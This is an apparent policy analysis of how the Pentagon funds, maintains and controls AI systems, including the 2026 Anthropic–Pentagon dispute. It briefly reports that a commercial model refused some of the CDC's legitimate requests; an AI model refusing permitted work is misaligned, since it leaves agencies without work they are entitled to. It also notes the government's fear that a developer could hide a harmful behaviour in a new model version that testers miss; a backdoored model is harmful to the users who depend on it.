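Maven's users need the software to work every day, so someone has to pay to maintain it long after the Pentagon signs the first contract. In conventional weapons programs, most of the lifetime cost comes from running and supporting the equipment. *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023) cites estimates of 72 percent in 2003 and 67 percent in 2014. Officials largely determine that spending when they approve the requirements, before a tenth of the lifetime budget has been spent. Cruickshank and Kohtz, both Army officers, warned that defense planners had given little or no thought to maintaining AI.

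### The work of maintenance

A model's accuracy can fall when conditions change, even though its weights do not degrade. A model that learned to spot vehicles in open country may miss them in a city, and a new camera or an enemy's decoys can have the same effect. A language model that sorts supply requests may start making mistakes when units adopt a new form.

| Task | What a frontier developer does for all customers | What only the government needs |
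|---|---|---|
| Watching accuracy | Looks for faults that affect many customers | Checks answers on its own tasks and data |
| Retraining or tuning | Trains new general models | Tunes a model on military data, or revises its instructions and reference documents |
| Retesting | Tests each version for general ability and safety | Repeats its own mission tests on each version |
| Security fixes | Repairs the public service and its filters | Repairs its own networks and any isolated copy |
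| Computing | Runs a shared cloud service | Buys or rents machines for classified work |
| Integration | Maintains standard connections for other software | Connects the model to military systems and keeps those links working |
| User training | Publishes general guides | Teaches staff to use the model within military procedures |

A developer spreads the cost of its own work over all its customers, so each agency pays a small share through the subscription price. The government pays for everything in the right-hand column, even when a contractor does the work.

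Monitoring accuracy is the maintenance task an agency most needs to do itself, especially on a classified network, where the developer can't see most of the questions. An office that sorts supply requests could keep 500 old requests with known correct answers and run them through the model every month, along with 100 recent ones that a clerk has checked. If accuracy falls only on the recent requests, the requests have probably changed, but if it falls on both sets, the model or the software around it probably has. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would help with the second problem by requiring a registry of each model's version history and performance on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms.

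How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast conditions change. Some models need it daily and others only once a year, according to Cruickshank and Kohtz. Staff can often avoid retraining a frontier model by rewriting its instructions or adding the new form to the documents it uses. Either change may take only an afternoon and requires no access to the weights.

### Contractors, soldiers or both

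Contractors or government staff can do all of this work, or the two can divide it. Cruickshank and Kohtz considered each option in a 2023 paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium.

Hiring a contractor for everything is the easiest option to plan. This option includes services that the developer runs and charges for by the request. Cruickshank and Kohtz object that heavy use of such a service quickly becomes expensive and that the service stops if the connection fails. They also think it is a mistake to separate the people who maintain a model from those who use it, because a unit's surroundings could change several times in one operation.

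Relying on government staff alone might cost less, but the military has too few experienced data scientists to design tests and decide how a model should be retrained. Carrying out the retraining is easier, and a soldier with a written guide can learn to do it without an advanced degree.

Cruickshank and Kohtz therefore recommend splitting the work between soldiers and contractors. Soldiers would do the frequent work, mainly monitoring and retraining, much as a unit's own mechanics service its trucks. Contractors would handle rarer and harder jobs, such as retiring and replacing a model.

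A year later they estimated what the hybrid would save. The formula in Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, is simple:

Maintenance cost = the sum, over every model and every task, of (hourly rate × hours spent on the task)

They applied it to an imaginary system that recognizes threats in images from a tank or drone. An armored brigade takes the system to a major training center once a year and uses it in one or two smaller exercises. At the training center, their average hours and contractor rates give these costs:

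| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Collecting and labeling data | 320 | $75 | $24,000 |
| Monitoring the data | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |
| Monitoring the model | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |
| Total | 680 | | $52,800 |

Retraining is the cheapest item, at 6 percent of the total. Most of the money goes to people who label images and watch for problems. Once a year, a senior data scientist also spends about 180 hours updating and certifying the model, which adds $21,600 at $120 an hour.

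In the hybrid version, a captain does the retraining and a staff sergeant does the monitoring and most of the labeling. Contractors still do the annual update and help with labeling. Cruickshank and Kohtz estimate that using only contractors would cost about $30.2 million for nine brigades over 20 years, and that the hybrid would save about $11.6 million, or 38 percent. The totals are higher than the hourly figures would produce, even with ordinary inflation, so they presumably include extra rounds of retraining and labeling.

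The size of the saving is uncertain. Cruickshank and Kohtz describe their hours as illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real brigade. They count a soldier's cost as salary plus $4 or $5 an hour for training, which leaves out housing, health care and pension. Their contractor rates are industry medians and may leave out overhead and profit. Soldiers also change jobs every few years, so the Army would have to keep training replacements. They did not estimate the cost of using government staff alone, so they compared the hybrid with only one of the two alternatives.

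The example also involves a small image model. Cruickshank and Kohtz left large language models to later research, but they suspected that users might tune these models almost while working with them, which would strengthen the case for in-house tuning. The hybrid partly suits a frontier model. Government staff can monitor the model's accuracy, keep the test questions and revise its instructions. But they can't retrain it unless the developer gives them access to the weights or offers a tuning service, so the division of labor depends on the contract.

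### Data rights

The government's rights in software it buys for defense depend mainly on who paid to develop it and whether the public can buy it too.

| Type of rights | When they usually apply | Can the government hire a rival to maintain the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Yes |
| Government-purpose | The government and the company both paid | Yes, for government work |
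| Restricted | The company paid, and the software is not a commercial product | Only for limited purposes, such as correcting faults |
| Commercial license | The company sells the software to the public | Only if the license allows it |

Government-purpose rights normally become unlimited after five years. For technical data such as drawings and manuals, "limited rights" apply instead of restricted rights. The government and the developer can also negotiate different terms for a price.

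Agencies normally get frontier models under a commercial license. Suppose such a model misreads a new abbreviation for a type of ammunition. An agency with the weights and permission to alter them could train the model on corrected examples, or hire any competent firm to do so. An agency with only a subscription can explain the abbreviation in the model's instructions, but if that doesn't work, it has to ask the developer for a fix and keep paying for the service in the meantime.

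If the agency has the weights but not the training data, it can train the model further, but it can't rebuild it from scratch or easily find the examples that caused a bad behavior. As the model ages, the agency will want a successor, which it can't make from the old weights alone. It then has to buy from the developer again or pay to switch to a competitor.

Owning the military's additions to a model is of limited help. An agency can tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Even if the agency pays for the adapter and owns it outright, the adapter is useless without the model it was trained for. The labeled examples used to train it are more valuable, because the agency can use them to tune another company's model.

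Cruickshank and Kohtz advise program offices to obtain at least government-purpose rights, since they expect the government and industry to share the cost of most military AI. That is good advice for test questions, labeled data and software that an integrator builds with Pentagon money, but it is unrealistic for the underlying frontier model unless the government offers the developer much more than a subscription.

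Program offices also fail to use the rights they have. Cruickshank and Kohtz cite a RAND study of weapon systems, which found that program offices did not understand their data rights. Vendors labeled material proprietary, and the government usually gave in to avoid a long court case.

Congress may make it harder for vendors to control maintenance. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data. Both chambers' bills also contain "right to repair" provisions that would let the military services fix more of their own equipment. But in November the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, doubted that major reforms of this kind would survive negotiations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Even if they do, an agency that doesn't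 have a model's weights could do little with permission to repair it.

### Subscription or self-hosting

An agency can avoid some of this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Whether that saves money depends on how much its staff use the model. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Let *p* be the developer's price per million tokens, *Q* the agency's yearly use in millions of tokens, *F* the fixed yearly cost of self-hosting, and *c* the running cost of self-hosting per million tokens.

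- Subscription cost = *pQ*
- Self-hosting cost = *F* + *cQ*
- Break-even usage = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

The example below uses published hourly rates for staff. The other figures are round numbers for illustration, and a real agency would replace them with quotes from suppliers.

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | $5 per million tokens | Illustrative |
| Four servers | $1.6 million every four years, or $400,000 a year | Illustrative |
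| Staff | Four data scientists at $60 an hour and a senior one at $120, for 2,000 hours each, or $720,000 a year | Rates from Cruickshank and Kohtz |
| Security reviews and retesting | $280,000 a year | Illustrative |
| Power and other running costs | $1 per million tokens | Illustrative |
| Capacity of the servers | 600 billion tokens a year | Illustrative |

Self-hosting has a fixed cost of $1.4 million a year but saves $4 per million tokens, so the two options break even at 350 billion tokens a year, when each costs $1.75 million. At 100 billion tokens, the subscription costs $0.5 million and self-hosting $1.5 million. At 500 billion, the subscription costs $2.5 million and self-hosting $1.9 million.

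An office worker who uses 20,000 tokens on each of 250 working days uses 5 million a year, so the agency would need 70,000 such workers to break even. If each person instead ran AI agents that used a million tokens a day, it would need only 1,400 people. An agency that expects to use many agents therefore has a much better reason to consider its own machines.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

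| Change | Break-even usage per year |
|---|---|
| None | 350 billion tokens |
| Another budget pays for the servers | 250 billion |
| Staff cost twice as much | 530 billion |
| The model's owner charges a $1 million yearly license fee | 600 billion |
| The subscription price falls to $2.50 | 933 billion |

The last figure is more than the four servers can handle. With eight, the agency would break even only by running them at full capacity all year. A price cut by the developer could therefore turn a sensible investment in servers into a loss.

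The calculation also assumes the two models are equally good, which is a bigger weakness than any of its price assumptions. If each of the 70,000 office workers spent one extra minute a day correcting the open-weight model's output, the agency would lose about 290,000 hours a year. At $40 an hour, that is nearly $12 million, several times the cost of either option. For ordinary office work, an agency should probably choose the better model and worry less about token prices. Self-hosting makes more sense for work that has to continue without an outside connection, or for which the government must control when the model changes.

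Buying in bulk can lower the subscription price. The Army spends $2.8 billion a year on software licenses through 120 contracts in seven offices, according to Federal News Network's *DISA expands enterprise software push across DoD* (2026). The Pentagon's information systems agency negotiates joint licenses that any part of the department can use. By June 2026 it had four in place and was preparing four more. Each takes about 18 months to set up, so a joint license for AI should cover whichever models the developer currently offers. A model named at the start of negotiations could be obsolete by the end.

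A large government building program would favor self-hosting. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, as part of a $350 billion package separate from the regular defense budget. An agency that could use these machines for free would have a lower break-even point, as in the second row of the table, though taxpayers would still pay for the servers. The agency would still need money every year for staff, power and testing. House appropriators made a related point about weapons, arguing that recurring purchases belong in the annual budget.

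### Which money pays for an update

Congress gives the Pentagon money in separate appropriation categories for different purposes. Officials must commit the money in each category within a set period, usually by signing a contract, but they can pay the resulting bills later.

| Type of money | What it usually buys | Time to commit it | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Designing, building and testing something new | Two years | Tuning a model for a new military task |
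| Procurement | Finished equipment and other large purchases | Three years (five for ships) | Servers for a classified data center |
| Operations and maintenance | Everyday running costs | One year | Subscriptions, cloud use and fault repairs |
| Military personnel | Pay for troops | One year | The sergeant who monitors the model |

The budget categories let Congress see whether it is paying for experiments, equipment or daily operations. They work for a truck, which engineers design, a factory then builds and mechanics later repair. Software is hard to fit into them because the same programmers may design, build and repair it in a single week.

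Under the usual rules, giving software a new ability is development, while keeping it working as before is maintenance. Suppose an agency pays a contractor to update a model that reads supply requests. The new version stops confusing two date formats, which is maintenance. It can also read photographs of damaged parts, which is arguably development. The contractor produced both improvements in one round of training, so it can't sensibly divide the bill between them. Officials who put the cost in the wrong category may break federal law, so a cautious office may delay the update while its lawyers decide.

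A subscription avoids much of this trouble because the developer pays for development and the agency buys a service with operations money. The trouble returns when the agency asks for its own version or builds software around the model. An official who starts with research money also has to find operations money later, a problem that made the Army distrust NIPRGPT.

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended a single type of money for software. The Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity* says the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2021 introduced a pilot version, Budget Activity 8 (BA-8). BA-8 is part of the research budget, so officials have two years to commit the money. But a program in the pilot can use it for software, hardware, cloud services, tools and prototypes that would normally need a mix of research, procurement and operations money,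 so it no longer matters whether an update counts as development or maintenance.

It is less clear how much this helps. Bianco and Hujber (2024), in *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)*, studied the Pentagon's reports to Congress on the pilot from October 2021 to February 2023. They found improvements but could not attribute them to BA-8, because most of the programs had joined other reforms at the same time. They also could not tell whether BA-8 works better for commercial software or for software that the military commissions. A single category still removes an obvious source of paperwork, and their findings do not suggest that it does harm.

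BA-8 was still a limited pilot in July 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. It can still include large programs. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $402.8 million in BA-8 money for department-wide data platforms, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*. HigherGov's *Acquisition Visibility* describes a smaller request of $17.5 million for a program that improves data on the Pentagon's own purchases.

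Military commands buy most of their AI software with operations and maintenance money, so it competes with training, repairs and fuel, and a commander who has to choose may well pick fuel over a software subscription. In 2026 the war with Iran drained those accounts, and the Navy's top admiral said the service was already cutting exercises and flight hours. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding but set none of it aside for AI software. The War on the Rocks article comes from Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to commands and acknowledges its interest in the money, but the article's account of how the funding works is plausible.

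The House committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend BA-8's flexibility to all military software. Officials could use research, procurement or operations money at any stage from development to retirement, and the Pentagon would have a year to rewrite its financial rules. A program could pay for new software from the account it already uses most.

Congress has been more reluctant to let officials move money between programs. The Army asked for "agile funding" authority over $2.4 billion for drones, defenses against them and electronic warfare in fiscal year 2026. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY ‘27* (2026) reports that appropriators refused the request and discouraged similar ones, though they merged more than a dozen budget lines. They argued that moving money without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and manufacturers. The House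 proposal is easier to defend because it changes the type of money a program may use, and Congress would still decide the amount.

None of this was law by mid-November, and the risk of a full-year stopgap had risen, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A stopgap usually lets an office renew an existing subscription, but it is a serious problem for an office whose AI use has doubled since last year, because the bill grows while the budget stays roughly the same.

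### The Palantir memorandum

The Pentagon's leadership can also fund an AI service at first and later pass the cost to the military services. On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memorandum titled "Funding Palantir". It directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller, who manages the budget, to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 31, 2027, and then to work with the military departments on "funding options" from April 2027 to December 2028 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

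Feinberg did not name a product, but he praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions. The memorandum may therefore be about Warp Speed, Palantir's software for manufacturers, though Aalok Mehta of CSIS connected the memorandum with programs like Maven.

If Palantir received the full $243.9 million over the first eight months and work continued at that rate, the remaining 21 months would cost the services about $640 million. This figure is only an illustration, because Feinberg set a ceiling for the first period and no amount for the second.

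The services' period begins in April 2027, halfway through fiscal year 2027, and the Pentagon had sent Congress its request for that year months before the memorandum. Unless the request already included this work, the services will have to take money from something else through September 2027. They had more time to include the work in their plans for fiscal year 2028, and the last three months of their period fall in fiscal year 2029. Feinberg also didn't identify the accounts that would supply the first $243.9 million, so it isn't clear which type of money the services would need to replace.

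Critics objected mainly to the lack of competition. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the memorandum "alarming" because Feinberg intended to give one company a contract without mentioning the rules on competition. Williams acknowledged that Feinberg might only have been asking subordinates for ideas, but said Feinberg should still explain why no other contractor was considered. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) made a similar point about the written justifications officials need when they skip competition.

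A Pentagon official replied that the memorandum was a routine planning directive like those the department issues for many companies, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details*. The official said it reflected the work of Business Operators for National Defense, a program Feinberg created in February to bring executives into defense purchasing. When Vincent asked for examples involving other companies, the official declined.

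The memorandum doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. Contracting officers could still write the justifications, or place orders under an existing contract such as the Army's agreement with Palantir. But their market research will have little influence on the choice if the deputy secretary has already named the supplier. The services may also find it hard to refuse a bill for software that their staff and suppliers have used for eight months. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed in June to require quarterly briefings on the executives' program and to limit the program's spending until the first briefing.

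### When a developer retires a model

Developers retire old models partly because each one uses computers that could run a newer one. With a subscription, the developer pays to create the replacement and the customer normally pays to adapt to it. An agency has to repeat its tests, revise its instructions, check connections to other software and perhaps retrain its staff. If it tuned the old model, it must also pay to tune the new one.

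One starting point for estimating the cost is Cruickshank and Kohtz's figure of $21,600 for 180 hours of senior work to update and certify one small image model. They warned that the time could vary wildly. At the same cost per application, an agency with 50 applications built on a retired model would pay about $1.1 million. Some applications would need only an hour's check, while a targeting system could need months of testing.

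An agency may also have to pay for a model change at short notice. If a developer announces in January that it will retire a model in June, the agency has to cover the change from an operations budget it set long before. It may postpone other work or move to the new model without enough testing.

Where an integrator provides the whole system, who pays for maintenance depends on the contract. The integrator bears the cost under a fixed subscription price, at least until renewal, but the government bears it if it pays by the hour. Cruickshank and Kohtz assign retirement and replacement to contractors, but contractors will usually charge for that work.

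An agency that hosts its own copy of a model can use it for as long as the license allows, but it has to pay for security work and suitable hardware itself while the developer concentrates on newer models. An agency with a subscription can instead ask for a contract that keeps the old and new models running side by side for several months. The developer would probably charge for this, but the agency could finish its tests before the old model was withdrawn.

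## Who controls use, updates and shutdown after delivery

When a developer retires a model, customers have to adapt on the developer's schedule. Even after the government has come to depend on a system, the developer may also keep more direct powers to forbid certain uses, change the model, and switch it off. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in two courts over who should hold these powers, and the court records are the best public evidence of how the powers work.

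### How the powers work

A developer can restrict a use by contract, usually through a usage policy that the customer accepts, or by training the model to refuse. A contractual ban depends on the customer obeying it, because the developer may never learn of a breach. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it keeps working on a government machine that the developer can't reach.

Who can change a model or switch it off depends on who hosts it. A developer that has handed over a copy can no longer do either to that copy, but it still decides what the next version will be like and whether the customer gets it.

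The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had over the copies of Claude it handed over, based on evidence that the government did not rebut. Once a model was running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read users' questions. It also could not patch the model like ordinary software. It had to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before use. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce its written usage policy for the Pentagon.

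Built-in limits can disrupt an agency's work even when no one intends it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The agency needed the developer's help to get its work done, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected bad faith.

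### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. While those bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon recorded no concern that the company was a security risk before March 2026.

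The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

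Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The exceptions it wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

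At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Michael later gave an example of what such a veto might mean, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

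If Michael's account is right, a ban on a general type of use could become a veto over an operation. For example, if a swarm of drones attacked a base too quickly for people to approve each shot, the commander might want Claude to direct the defense. Anthropic would say the contract had excluded this use long ago, but the commander would need a company's permission in the middle of an attack. The Pentagon was right that emergencies don't fit neatly into categories agreed months earlier, even though Anthropic was also right that it had asked for no role in ordinary operations.

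The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

### The designation and the two court cases

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defense.

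The Pentagon issued formal designations in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for defense systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acting to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
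| Latest ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| What is pending | The government's appeal of an earlier injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

In a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during combat, and that the company had grown hostile in negotiations and in the press. On March 17 he told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to shut off or alter the model around an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By summer the government had shifted its case from Anthropic's power to shut Claude off to its power to change it. The government's lawyers said that real-time access was not their true concern, and that they feared Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

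The narrower fear is more plausible, because any developer could hide a harmful behavior in a new model and testers might miss it. But it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust, based mainly on the company's public criticism. The Northern District of California ruled that open insistence on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied the company a hearing. Michael weakened his own case when he emailed Amodei, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

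The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a financial risk to one company against court management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September they upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which counts as manipulating the product. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

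The difference between the two laws explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. The courts may have disagreed partly because the California court was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it is a poor explanation for forbidding a truck manufacturer with an Army contract to use Claude for its civilian payroll.

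Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate", like the words around it, should imply deception, because otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces an unwelcome restriction. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a law firm analysis in National Law Review, similarly concludes that a company that can push an update could "manipulate" its product, and one that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" access. The Pentagon must still find that a designation is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but this is a weak safeguard because the majority accepted the Pentagon's wish for a "clean break" over a review of each system.

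Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicts that the full court will take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the breadth of the ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

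For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. The California court's order blocks the government from enforcing Trump's wider ban, so civilian agencies may use Claude. The government's appeal in California was on hold until the Washington ruling, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* listed it as continuing in October.

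### OpenAI's agreement compared

OpenAI's classified-network agreement of early 2026 also allows lawful use, subject to three red lines. The red lines on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons largely match Anthropic's bans. The two companies differed more in what they could do after delivery.

| Power | Anthropic on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding uses | Two contractual bans, plus whatever training made the model refuse | Three red lines, backed by safety training and by classifiers that can block requests |
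| Changing the system | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tested first | OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, with full discretion over its safety stack |
| Switching it off | Impossible | Presumably possible, since OpenAI delivers the model only through a cloud service |
| Seeing how it is used | No direct view | OpenAI's security-cleared engineers stay involved |

The Pentagon removed Anthropic, which couldn't interfere with its models once they were deployed, and signed with OpenAI, which keeps working on its system every day. This makes sense if the Pentagon cared most about the principle that the military may do whatever the law allows, but less sense if it was mainly worried about interference during an operation, because OpenAI has more technical means to interfere than Anthropic had.

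Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's protective layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government cited in court. He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his company's place, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. OpenAI's safeguards could be stronger than Anthropic's because a classifier, unlike a contractual ban, can block a forbidden request. But OpenAI's red lines may be weaker if they forbid only what the law already forbids. A classifier is also only as strict as the company's reading of the contract, and OpenAI has a commercial reason not to block its customer often.

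### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has tried to settle some of these questions with a standard contract clause. In March 2026 it published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for all its contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have overridden a seller's own terms of service on AI wherever the two conflicted (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). It would also have banned components made or controlled by foreign companies.

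After industry objected, GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final version on September 28. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause is narrower and applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own accounts is exempt. GSA also replaced a set of "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity.

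The clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts. It is a "deviation" from GSA's acquisition regulation, which let the agency act before completing the rulemaking process. That process is still to come and will include another round of public comment, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

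The final clause gives agencies more information about a model without giving them control of it. The government owns its data and anything a contractor develops specially for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. The contractor can't train on government data without permission. It must give the agency "commercially reasonable" ways to oversee the model and intervene. It must also notify the agency of changes to the model and plan for the end of the contract, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

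A company that builds a product around another developer's model has to meet these duties even though it doesn't control the model. If the developer replaces the model without warning, the company may break its promise to the government. It therefore needs matching promises from the developer, which a small firm may struggle to get from a company like OpenAI or Google.

### The June 2026 memorandum

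For national security systems, President Trump went further on June 5 with memorandum NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval (White House). It is slightly unclear whether the words about approval apply only to modifications or also to the other actions. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* applies them to all of these actions, so a company could disable a system if the government agreed first. This reading is more sensible, since the government might well want a developer to shut down a system that an enemy had broken into.

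The word "capability" sets a high standard, because a contract can forbid OpenAI to switch off its service but can't make it unable to. However, Trump allowed agencies to rely on "contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be enough in practice. If agencies take "capability" literally, they will need their own copies of models on machines that they or another contractor control, which is roughly how the Pentagon had used Claude. OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack also fits badly with the memorandum, unless the two sides have since agreed that the Pentagon approves significant changes.

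Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through Palantir. The memorandum doesn't define a pattern, but the wording suggests that one refusal would not be enough. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year when national security requires it, but must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

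NSPM-11 binds only agencies, so it affects a developer mainly through the contracts that agencies write. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause predates the memorandum by five months and limits only the developer's power to forbid uses. GSA's clause covers changes, but it requires the developer only to notify the agency, while NSPM-11 requires approval. Neither clause fully implements the memorandum. A clause that did would have to define a material change, name the official who approves it and set a deadline for the decision. Without a deadline, a developer might wait weeks for permission to fix a security hole.

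Civil liberties groups object to the memorandum for a different reason. Although it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders accountable for obeying privacy law, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its references to constitutional rights as lip service. The criticism has some merit, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not restrict surveillance that no law prohibits.

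### Should the state alone decide on lawful uses?

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Trump and Hegseth made the same argument more angrily. It can be set out in steps:

1. Decisions about military force belong to elected leaders and the chain of command under them, because voters can remove those leaders.
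2. The law already limits what the military may do, and Congress and the courts can tighten the limits.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those leaders and gives it to executives nobody elected.
4. Commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work during it.
5. A company that supplies the military should therefore accept every lawful use.

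Amodei accepted the first step. Thayer (2026) relies mostly on the fourth in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies. Thayer argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei's point about surveillance is an objection to the second step. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records about where people went and what they bought. A shortage of analysts used to limit what it could learn from them. A language model could read them all and write a profile of every person without any official breaking a law written with human readers in mind. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive rather than a law, and NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update it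 within 90 days. The Pentagon, as the customer, can therefore change part of what "lawful" means.

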